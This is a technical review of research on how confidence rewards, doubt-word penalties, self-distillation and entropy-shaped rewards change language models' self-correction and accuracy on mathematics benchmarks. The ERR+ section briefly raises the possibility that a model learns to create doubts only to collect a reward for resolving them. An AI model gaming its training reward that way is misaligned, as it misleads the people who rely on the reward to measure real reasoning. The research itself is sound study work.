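If training only made a model settle on its initial majority answer to each problem, average accuracy could still rise, but never above the share of problems where that answer was right. Some models exceed this limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that, on problems outside the training set, the majority answer changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would from repeated sampling alone.

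They attribute this to all problems sharing the model's parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Updates from wrong labels point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while updates from right labels share a direction and add up. In one early batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them.

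The argument depends on the errors being unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of correct labels at random, the update kept its direction, but it did not when they flipped the same share by a common rule based on response length. A self-certainty reward, which favours confident responses on every problem, also matched the correct-answer update less well than majority voting did. Majority voting's close match holds only for individual updates, and training with correct answers still gave better final results.

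Errors seem to stop cancelling out when the model collapses to a single answer. Once the votes on many problems drift towards 1, the wrong labels all push the model in the same direction. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the accuracy of the majority labels fall steadily before the model's own accuracy dropped sharply. Training on three Qwen3 models became stable when they left out every problem with a wrong majority answer, which in effect meant training on correct labels. In these runs, rewarding agreement on wrong answers caused the damage, and growing certainty about right answers did not cause a collapse.

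Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer but consistent collapse with 512 or more. When they trained on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong, accuracy on other benchmarks still improved.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses a simplified model to explain why the number of problems matters. Each problem has two possible answers and its own parameter. Another parameter, shared by all the problems, shifts their answers in the same direction, like a general preference for answering 1. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets the signal from all of them. When there are few problems, each settles on its own answer before the shared preference grows, but when there are many, they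 settle more slowly and the shared preference has time to determine their answers.

With three votes per problem, the speed at which a problem moves towards its own majority answer is proportional to

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the share of that answer. The speed rises until p is about 0.79 and then falls. Suppose a small push moves every problem towards the same answer. Below 0.79, problems that already favour that answer pull harder, and those that oppose it pull less, so the push grows. Above 0.79 the opposite happens and the push dies out. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

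N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[0.096/F(p)]),

where p is now the share at the start, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, δ is the size of the initial push and 0.096 is the maximum of F. In simulations with λ = 0.1, this number rose from 189 when the majority share started at 54% to 8,740 when it started at 75%. Problems that all started above 79% never collapsed, however many there were.

The protection is less reliable in a real network. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. In one setting, almost every problem started in the safe range, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

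Evidence from language models is mixed. He et al. found that a distilled reasoning model stayed stable, while an ordinary base model of the same size, which started with higher entropy, collapsed within 200 steps. But Zhang et al. found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse from the start, even though its initial entropy was much lower than its base version's. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.6% to 49.6% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Low token entropy before training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't get worse, and it may not mean that the model's answers agree in the way Ding's theory requires.

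### Fewer words of doubt

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring what confidence training does to hesitation. They counted 14 "transitional words" in responses to MATH-500 during self-certainty training. For Qwen3-1.7B, the words became steadily rarer while accuracy first rose and then fell:

| Training steps | Frequency of transitional words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 58.7 |
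| 20 | 0.044 | 62.1 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 57.1 |
| 60 | 0.038 | 56.3 |
| 80 | 0.034 | 53.2 |

In their interpretation, the model starts out underconfident and wastes effort on doubt, then becomes overconfident and stops looking for other approaches. In one example, the task was to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained model found the right remainder, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens but kept checking it until it hit the 3,072-token limit. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it added up the terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

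The early gains owe a lot to formatting and finishing on time. For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhang and colleagues counted right answers with and without the required format:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the model gained 28 correctly formatted right answers but solved two fewer problems overall. The paper's text swaps the totals of right and wrong answers at step 40. It gives 235 right answers, but the paper's own accuracy figure for that step, 52.6%, fits 261. The model therefore lost 30 right answers over the 40 steps, not the 56 that the text implies.

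Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, kept improving on MATH-500, from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with strong knowledge of a subject can reason well with fewer transitional words, but their word counts don't include this model. Training may also have ended before the model's accuracy peaked. A larger mathematics model that Shafayat and colleagues trained with majority voting collapsed only after several hundred steps.

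The word counts are weak evidence that self-correction declined. The list includes "wait", "check" and "maybe", but also "if" and "let", which are common in any mathematical argument. The drop in word frequency also doesn't always coincide with the drop in accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 steps and then hardly changed, while accuracy fell from 57.1% at step 20 to 52.2% at step 80. There are no matching counts for a model trained with correct answers, so some of the decline in frequency may be due to reinforcement learning in general.

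Intuitor's results also show that a confidence reward need not make a model reason less. Zhao and colleagues used the same self-certainty reward and base model, Qwen2.5-3B, and found that responses to mathematics problems became longer. Models trained on programming problems began to explain their reasoning before writing code. A model can apparently become more confident by working through a problem more fully, at least early in training. Self-certainty also separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after GRPO.

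None of these studies measured how often a model found and repaired its own mistakes. The missing words could be late double-checks, which rarely change an answer, or doubts that would have led to a correction. Researchers could test this by giving models from before and after confidence training the same half-finished solutions, each containing an error, and comparing how many they repair. A third model, trained for as long with a reward based on correct answers, would show how much of any difference came from the confidence reward.

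## Training that penalizes expressed doubt

A confidence reward affects written doubt only indirectly. Kim and colleagues penalized words that express doubt, which is the most direct test so far of whether discouraging doubt does harm. Other experiments trained models to imitate text with little doubt. Accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics problems fell with both methods, but the training usually changed other things besides the amount of doubt.

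### A penalty on ten words

Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO, capping the advantage at −0.5 wherever the model wrote one of their ten doubt words, such as "wait", "maybe" or "check". With eight rollouts per problem, the cap changes the advantage of a doubt word as follows:

| Right answers out of eight | Doubt word in a right rollout | Doubt word in a wrong rollout |
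|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 → −0.50 | −0.38 → −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.73 → −0.50 | −0.58, unchanged |
| 6 | +0.58 → −0.50 | −1.73, unchanged |

Training therefore makes the model less likely to use a doubt word, whether or not the word helped. If the cap also applies when all eight rollouts get the same score, it discourages doubt even on problems that would otherwise provide no training signal.

A milder penalty would let the model keep doubt words whose advantage outweighs it. For example, subtracting 0.1 from the advantage of each doubt word would still leave the "Wait" in the opening example at +1.63. The cap instead pushes the model to remove doubt words altogether, even useful ones, which is harsher than most penalties a developer would choose.

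Responses became shorter and accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because ordinary GRPO raised the same model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. Under GRPO, responses also grew slightly longer and doubt words became more common.

The result comes from a single model that learned to reason by imitating traces full of doubt. Some distilled models of this kind also lost a lot of accuracy when researchers banned doubt words at answer time, so a model that developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning might be harmed less.

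The word list is also a rough measure of doubt. Kim and colleagues checked it by having GPT-5 pick out expressions of uncertainty in 9,600 traces from eight models. The ten words covered 75% to 93% of the occurrences of the most common expressions, but missed others such as "let me verify" and "I think". The cap also treats the listed words as doubt when they express none, as in "check the case n = 0" and "the most likely outcome".

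On a set of fairly hard problems, the untrained model wrote about 180 of the penalized words per response, while GPT-5.4 counted about 21 expressions of uncertainty per response. The two counts may come from different problems, and GPT-5.4 may have counted several words as one expression. Still, a gap this large suggests that many of the penalized words did not express a separate doubt.

Shorter responses could also explain the drop in accuracy. A model that writes less also calculates less and tries fewer methods, and this experiment can't separate those losses from the loss of doubt. Kim and colleagues also don't report a run that penalized ten other common words. A negative advantage inside a correct rollout pushes the model away from text that worked, so penalizing words like "so" and "then" might have lowered accuracy too. Accuracy alone also can't show whether the model corrected fewer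 of its errors or made more of them.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

Training can also remove doubt without penalizing any particular word. In self-distillation, one model serves as both student and teacher. Both get the problem, but only the teacher also gets a correct solution. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's. This method is attractive because the student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole rollout, and because developers don't need a stronger model as the teacher.

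In the on-policy version, the student writes a rollout and the teacher assigns its own probabilities to each next token of that text. Training then minimizes

Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at t ‖ teacher's probabilities at t),

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Roughly, a token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, and the word becomes rarer. If the teacher gives it 0.30, the signal is +0.41.

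A teacher that has the solution rarely needs to write "wait". In a blog post about this work, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that such a teacher reasons confidently and directly, and that the student may pick up the same apparent certainty even though it doesn't have the solution that justified it.

In principle, the teacher could train the student to doubt wrong steps and trust correct ones. After "which makes 53", a teacher that knows the answer is 47 could make "Wait" more likely, and after a correct step it could make the word less likely. In practice, teachers seem to be poor at this. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which teachers that had the solution could not consistently tell right student answers from wrong ones.

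Kim and colleagues tested how the solution changes a model's writing by varying how much help the prompt contained. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
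| Final write-up of a solution | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the number of doubt words fell about 21-fold. Shorter responses account for a factor of seven of that drop, and a lower density of doubt words accounts for a factor of three. Average token entropy also fell, from 0.385 to 0.218.

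### Fine-tuning on 800 correct traces

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 responses, all with correct answers. The model had written one set without help, using about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other with the full solution in view, using about 2,000.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
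| After unguided traces | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| After solution-guided traces | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Results from the unguided set show that fine-tuning on 800 of the model's own traces does little harm in itself. But fine-tuning on the guided set lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 34.6 points, or more than ten of the 30 problems. A trace that reaches the correct answer can therefore still be bad training data.

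It is less clear that the lack of expressed doubt caused the damage. The guided traces also taught the model to finish in 2,000 tokens on problems where it would otherwise use far more. And because the traces were written with the solution in view, they can contain results without derivations. Kim and colleagues note that these traces presuppose information the model won't have later. A model that learns to skip derivations this way will guess, however often it writes "wait". The 27-point loss on MATH-500, where the model was already right 92% of the time, also looks too large to come only from lost error correction.

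In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues told each of five models to proceed directly and express no uncertainty, without showing it a solution. They then fine-tuned each model on 800 correct traces written under this instruction. The table gives results on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 → 6.7 | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 → 3.3 | 5 → 1 |
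| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 → 10.0 | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 → 30.0 | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 → 43.3 | 24 → 13 |

All five models got worse. The three standard models each solved only two to four fewer problems, which is weak evidence on its own, and they rarely expressed doubt to begin with. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 11 fewer, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

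Part of that loss could come from how the researchers sampled the answers. For each original model, they report the better result from two settings of temperature, which controls randomness. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at temperature 0.7 with the least likely tokens excluded, 70.0% at 0.7 with all tokens allowed, and 50.0% at temperature 0, where it always writes the most likely token. Kim and colleagues used temperature 0 for another group of fine-tuned models but don't state the temperature for the ones discussed here. If it was also 0, the fair comparison would be between 50.0% and 43.3%, a difference of two problems.

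The experiment also has no control copy of each model fine-tuned on ordinary traces for the same problems. Keeping only problems the model could solve under the instruction probably favoured easy ones, and the instruction may have changed more than the wording of the traces.

This is nonetheless one of the few training experiments that measured self-correction. After fine-tuning, the reasoning models made fewer proactive corrections, roughly as few as standard models. The drop is partly due to how the measure is defined, because a proactive correction has to start with expressed doubt. A model that repaired its errors silently would score zero. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that silent repairs did not fully replace the explicit ones, but silent repairs may still have become more common.

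Fine-tuning can also add doubt. Kim and colleagues trained several models on about 800 examples that were written by stronger reasoning models and full of words like "wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by as much as 2.6 times in three of the Qwen models. Other models of similar size and initial accuracy became much worse after the same training. Before training, those models had assigned very low probability to the doubt words, so the examples fit poorly with how they already wrote. The gains may also come partly from the rest of the reasoning in the examples, since stronger models wrote it.

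### When the teacher grades every token

Fine-tuning on finished traces trains a model to copy text it might never have produced. On-policy self-distillation instead trains the student on its own rollouts, but it can still remove expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues tested one form, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), on mathematics problems. When the teacher was given the full solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, relative to its starting accuracy. The relative loss on AIME 2024 was 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, both in thinking mode. Losses were smaller when the teacher was given only the final write-up.

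GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. The teacher's probabilities may explain the drop after SDPO, since they diverged from the student's more at doubt words than elsewhere. At a "Hmm" that opened a thought, the divergence was up to 6.8 times the average.

Token entropy in the DeepSeek model moved in the same directions, rising from 0.378 to 0.401 under GRPO and falling to 0.248 under SDPO. In Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, SDPO left entropy almost unchanged (0.100 to 0.099), while GRPO raised it to 0.291. Self-distillation can therefore keep a model's uncertainty steady instead of reducing it.

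One pair of traces shows how accuracy can be lost. The problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The SDPO model worked out that each column's digits must sum to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It had written down the equation for the column numbers but didn't check it before answering. The GRPO model used that equation to get the correct answer, 45, then checked several examples. In the abridged trace that Kim and colleagues print, however, each of its doubts leads it to recheck something that was already right, so none corrects an error.

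Kim and colleagues also compared doubt words with the rest of the vocabulary. In two models, SDPO removed about 12 uses of each doubt word per response on average, while the average change over all words was less than one. They conclude that training affects doubt selectively. But most words in a vocabulary appear too rarely to drop by 12 uses per response, so words as common as "wait" would have made a better comparison.

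Two of their results suggest that the number of doubt words is only part of the explanation. GRPO also reduced doubt in Qwen3-8B in its long-reasoning mode, yet accuracy stayed roughly stable, so some of that doubt was unnecessary. When the researchers asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible, its solutions contained about 10 doubt words per 1,000 tokens, more than twice as many as before. Students trained with this teacher did slightly better but still lost much of their accuracy. Doubt written by a model that already has the answer may rarely reflect real uncertainty, so copying it may teach the student little about when to doubt.

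An independent group found a similar decline. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). Each model's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points.

They also varied the teacher, which separates the effect of the solution from the effect of distillation. The student was always Qwen3-1.7B:

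| Teacher | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2 |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped the student, but this effect reversed when the teacher was given the solution. All the training runs had the same limit of 4,096 tokens per rollout, so short rollouts alone can't explain the reversal. Kaur and colleagues found that where the student had begun to reconsider, the larger teacher favoured the words that started the reconsideration if it didn't have the solution, but discouraged them if it did. Trained students also wrote fewer words of doubt, checking and backtracking per unit of length, so shorter traces don't fully explain the drop.

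The harm depended on how long the models could reason. Students trained by self-distillation did as well as the original models or better with a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, probably because more of their answers fitted within it. At around 32,000 tokens and above, the advantage shrank or reversed. This would fit with the students having lost the habit of using extra tokens to reconsider, although any training that makes a model stop early would have a similar effect.

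Adhinarta and colleagues dispute how much the solution matters. In the original OPSD setup, the teacher reasons at length and the student doesn't. They found that the teacher assigned nearly the same probabilities to the student's text whether or not it was given the solution, and they attribute most of the method's reported gains to the transfer of long reasoning from teacher to student.

The disagreement may come from differences in the kind of text the teacher grades. Kaur and colleagues measured the share of positions where the teacher gave no token a probability of 25% or more. In long reasoning traces, the median share fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher was given the full solution. In the short, direct responses of an instruction-tuned model, it stayed near 6%. The student's accuracy barely changed after training with long reasoning switched off, from 59.1% to 59.0%, but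 fell to 53.2% after training with it on. Giving the teacher a solution apparently has the most effect where the student would otherwise have reasoned at length.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

SDPO's developers had reported better results than GRPO in science, tool use and programming, with shorter responses and fewer words expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues suspected that problem variety explained the difference from the mathematics results. The chemistry data had 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test used new questions of the same types. The programming benchmark used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The mathematics training set had about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests used different ones.

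Researchers tested the effect of training set size by training Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. The success on small sets fits the theoretical prediction that a policy can do well on known problems without backtracking.

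The benefit did not carry over to new problems. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, the models trained with SDPO on the fewest problems had the largest drops in both performance and use of doubt words. GRPO on a single problem improved accuracy on these tests for a while and then stopped helping, so a small training set alone was not enough to cause the harm.

Adhinarta and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the domains where SDPO had done well. They trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested it on all five. Training on chemistry raised chemistry accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7% with SDPO and to 68.9% with GRPO. But average accuracy in the other four domains fell by 16.6 points after SDPO and rose by 1.6 after GRPO. SDPO training on biology, physics or materials science also hurt performance in other domains. SDPO training on tool use caused almost no change in the other domains, but it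 didn't improve tool use either.

For programming, they split the problems so that half never appeared in training. These are the changes in accuracy on the unseen half after 200 steps, averaged over four runs:

| Model | GRPO (points) | SDPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO improved all three models by 17 to 18 points on the problems they had trained on, even when the test cases were new. The models had learned those problems but not a better way to solve others. In eight attempts at a training problem, Qwen3-14B also produced fewer distinct programs after SDPO than after GRPO, which is evidence that it explored less.

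These results make the exception for chemistry and programming much narrower than it first seemed, but they also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve doubt. Adhinarta and colleagues calculated which change in the model would most increase its reward on unseen problems, then compared it with the change each training method made. The changes made by SDPO and OPSD matched it less closely than GRPO's and often went in an opposing direction. Self-distillation may therefore damage several reasoning habits at once, of which doubt is only the easiest to count. The ten-word penalty avoids this problem because it uses no teacher and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. Repeating it on more models, with a penalty on other common words for comparison, would be more informative than another test of self-distillation.

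## Training that penalizes uncertainty selectively

The ten-word penalty and the confidence rewards act on a model's uncertainty wherever it appears. Developers who want shorter reasoning usually aim to remove only the doubt that wastes tokens. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce uncertainty only at certain points, on certain problems or in certain answers, and nearly all of them also reward correct answers. Most reportedly maintain or improve accuracy while shortening traces by up to two-thirds. These results are the best evidence so far that a model can lose much of its uncertainty without reasoning worse.

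### Rewarding a steady decline

In *ETR*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that traces were shorter when entropy tended to fall from step to step than when it tended to rise. Their Entropy Trend Reward favours a falling trend. They split each trace into T steps and measure the entropy Hₜ at each one.

The simplest such reward would add up the reductions, H₁ − H₂, H₂ − H₃ and so on. All the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves the first entropy minus the last and ignores the path between them. Xiong and colleagues instead keep a running trend that starts at S₁ = 0,

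Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ),

and add up the values of Sₜ. With γ = 0.9, a drop in entropy counts in full at the step where it happens and a little less at each later step.

Here are two invented traces. In the second, the model doubts its work at step 3, goes back and recovers.

| | Entropy at steps 1 to 5 | First minus last | Trend reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.81 |
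| Backtracking | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Rearranging the sum shows where doubt costs most:

trend reward = Σₜ γ^(T−t) (H₁ − Hₜ).

Each step adds to the reward the amount by which its entropy falls below the first step's, multiplied by a weight that shrinks by 10% for every step back from the end. The spike at step 3 lowers the reward by 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49. The same spike 50 steps before the end would lower it by 0.003. In a long trace, the reward barely affects early exploration but penalizes late uncertainty at nearly full strength.

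The formula doesn't guarantee shorter traces, since a sixth step at 0.2 would raise the steady trace's score from 1.81 to 2.43. Xiong and colleagues found the shortening by experiment.

A wrong answer earns −1 and a right one earns 1 plus a small multiple of the trend reward. If some rollouts for a problem are wrong, the difference between right and wrong answers dominates, and a right answer with a spike in uncertainty still gets a positive advantage. If all five rollouts are right and one of them backtracks, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.0 and the others +0.5, however small the multiple is. The method therefore discourages uncertainty on problems the model reliably solves, even when that uncertainty led it to correct a mistake, but not on problems it still gets wrong in some rollouts.

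Xiong and colleagues trained on 7,000 difficult mathematics problems. These are averages over AMC 2023, AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 58.1 → 68.0 | 8,500 → 2,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5 → 77.1 | 8,700 → 4,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 → 79.1 | 8,900 → 5,100 |

Part of the DeepSeek model's gain comes from a weak starting point. It originally scored 24.2% on GPQA, about the same as guessing. Its responses averaged 11,300 tokens under a limit of 16,384, so many were probably cut off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, measured 48.9% for the same model on GPQA with different sampling settings. Performance after training also depended heavily on γ. The trained model solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems with γ at 0.9, but 8 with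 γ at 0.8.

A variant trained with the first-minus-last reward averaged 63.4%, so the trend itself accounts for a little under half of the ten-point gain. Another variant was rewarded for low average entropy throughout the trace. It matched the untrained model's accuracy on AMC (80.0%) and AIME (43.3%) with less than half the tokens, and it used words such as "wait" and "maybe" far less often.

The trend reward kept a moderate number of these words, but that doesn't show that the model could still repair errors. In one trace that Xiong and colleagues print, the trained model correctly calculates that an octagon has sides of 12 cm, writes "Wait, is that right?" and confirms the result. They did not count how many errors the models repaired, but they tested the models on unfamiliar material. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen3-4B improved from 41.5% to 53.7% on a programming benchmark,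 and the DeepSeek model stayed at 75.0% with about a quarter of the tokens.

### Penalizing isolated spikes

To reward stable reasoning, Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, penalize sudden jumps in entropy, which they treat as signs of unreliable reasoning. They convert each token's entropy into a z-score, its distance from the trace's average in standard deviations. If the highest z-score exceeds 1.5, they subtract the excess from the reward. A second term rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes confidence in wrong ones, and a third rewards following the required format.

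This penalty is largest when a single token is uncertain in an otherwise certain trace. If one token in 100 has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the rest have none, that token's z-score is 9.95 and the penalty is 8.45, whereas the term for confidence and correctness can add at most 1. If half the tokens have that entropy, the highest z-score is only 1 and there is no penalty. The penalty applies whether the answer is right or wrong, so it leaves much less uncertainty unpenalized than the trend reward does.

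The tests are too small to be conclusive. Zou and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 problems from MATH-500 and tested it on another 100. Accuracy rose from 34% to 37%, a gain of three problems. They report that this is statistically significant, but the standard error for a score of 34% on 100 problems is almost five points. The share of responses in the required format also rose, from 52% to 96%, which could easily account for the three extra correct answers. Calibration improved, with the average gap between stated confidence and correctness falling from 0.38 to 0.29. Zou and colleagues did not measure backtracking or self-correction.

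### Rewarding doubt that the model resolves

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward every drop in entropy from one token to the next and ignore the rises:

score = Σₜ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0) / ln(T + 1),

where T is now the number of tokens in the reasoning and 0.01 filters out noise. If the five steps in the earlier example were tokens, the drops would total 0.8 in the steady trace and 1.2 in the backtracking one, before the filter. This method therefore prefers the backtracking trace, which the trend reward ranks lower. The total of all drops equals the net fall plus all the rises, so a doubt earns a bonus as soon as the model resolves it.

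Only right answers get this bonus. A second training phase rewards right answers that are shorter than others for the same problem. Jiang, Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding shorter answers from the start would cut off exploration before it produces results. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both rewards from the start, it averaged 62.6%, slightly below the 63.0% it scored before this training.

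All the training problems came from GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems. The tests added MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and science questions from a general knowledge benchmark:

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | ERR+ (%) | Tokens, untrained → ERR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 63.0 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 6,818 → 5,450 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 79.2 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 5,012 → 4,495 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 5,744 → 5,193 |
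| Qwen3-8B | 82.0 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 6,025 → 5,651 |

The last two token averages follow from the paper's results on each benchmark. The averages it prints, 4,752 and 5,451, are too low.

The 68.4% is also too favourable. The paper describes it as the best of four runs, but reports a mean of 66.1% and a standard deviation of 0.61 points for those runs. With those figures, no single run could exceed about 67.2%, so the 68.4% may combine the best score on each benchmark from different runs. The mean is still about two points above GRPO.

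It is less clear that the reward for drops caused the gain, because the paper caps the bonus at 0.5. Before training, the smallest model already averaged 65 drops of more than 0.5 nats per 1,000 tokens of reasoning on GSM8K. Without the cap, those drops alone would earn a bonus of 1.4. If most right answers reached the cap, those answers got the same bonus, and the first phase differed little from ordinary training.

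A model might also learn to create doubts just to resolve them. Jiang, Wang and colleagues looked for this by counting how often entropy switched between rising and falling. They counted 1,013 switches per trace after GRPO and 610 after ERR+, but the ERR+ traces were also shorter by about the same proportion. They did not measure whether the models corrected their errors. On GPQA, which is very different from grade-school arithmetic, the smallest model scored 31.6% after ERR+, compared with 29.3% after GRPO and 27.8% before training.

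### Easy problems and hard ones

*ETR* and *ERR+* both tested PEAR, an earlier method that penalizes high average entropy in the trace, and got opposite results. On AIME 2024, PEAR raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 53.3% to 70.0% in *ETR* and lowered it from 56.7% to 33.3% in *ERR+*. The training problems may explain the difference, though other settings differed too. *ETR* trained PEAR on challenging mathematics, while *ERR+* trained it on grade-school problems, where a model can do well with little doubt and may learn to stop doubting.

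Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, adjust training to each problem's difficulty. They keep a running estimate of the model's accuracy on every problem and call a problem hard if its estimate is below the average for the training set. The entropy bonus is five times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones. The length penalty applies only to right answers, and only when the model is doing better on the problem than its running estimate. It compares the answer's length with that of the shortest right answer the model has given to that problem.

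The length penalty also indirectly penalizes uncertainty. In the training runs that Luo and colleagues plot, a stronger length penalty led to lower policy entropy.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained with the difficulty-aware method on 5,000 mathematics problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. Its average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.3%, while its average response length fell from 6,597 to 4,135 tokens. Training with an ordinary length penalty instead gave 69.8% and 5,778 tokens. The ordinary penalty reduced the number of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once from 24 to 23, while the difficulty-aware method kept all 24. These small differences only weakly support the claim that pressure on length harms exploration.

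In the printed formula, the weight of the entropy bonus follows cos(πt/T), where t is the training step and T is the total number of steps, so it turns negative halfway through training. If the code follows the formula, the second half of training penalizes entropy, most strongly on hard problems. Luo and colleagues describe the schedule only as a gradual reduction. A second version of the method avoids this problem by raising the advantage of high-entropy tokens on hard problems only. It reached the same average accuracy with 4,698 tokens. The paper doesn't report a count of repaired errors or a test outside mathematics for either version.

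### Trimming the end of correct traces

Ordinary training can itself add checks after the model has reached an answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that words for checking became more common during GRPO, both before and after the final answer first appeared. Removing some of those that come after the answer may only undo a side effect of training.

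Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the late parts of a trace contribute. They cut the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at high-entropy words such as "wait" and had the model answer from what remained. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

Their training method, Adaptive Entropy-Sparing, uses the shortest right answer in each group of rollouts as a reference. It lowers a token's advantage only if the token meets three conditions:

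1. It belongs to a right answer that is longer than the reference.
2. It comes after the point where the reference ended.
3. Its entropy is in the top 10% for that trace.

The reduction grows with the token's distance past the reference and with the rollout's excess length. Suppose the reference has 1,000 tokens and the longest right answer in the group has a high-entropy "wait" at token 2,000, where the reduction is 2 × ln 2 = 1.39. If six of eight rollouts are right, its advantage falls from +0.58 to −0.81, so training discourages it. If only two are right, its advantage falls from +1.73 to +0.35, so training still encourages it. A "wait" at token 500 keeps its full advantage in both cases.

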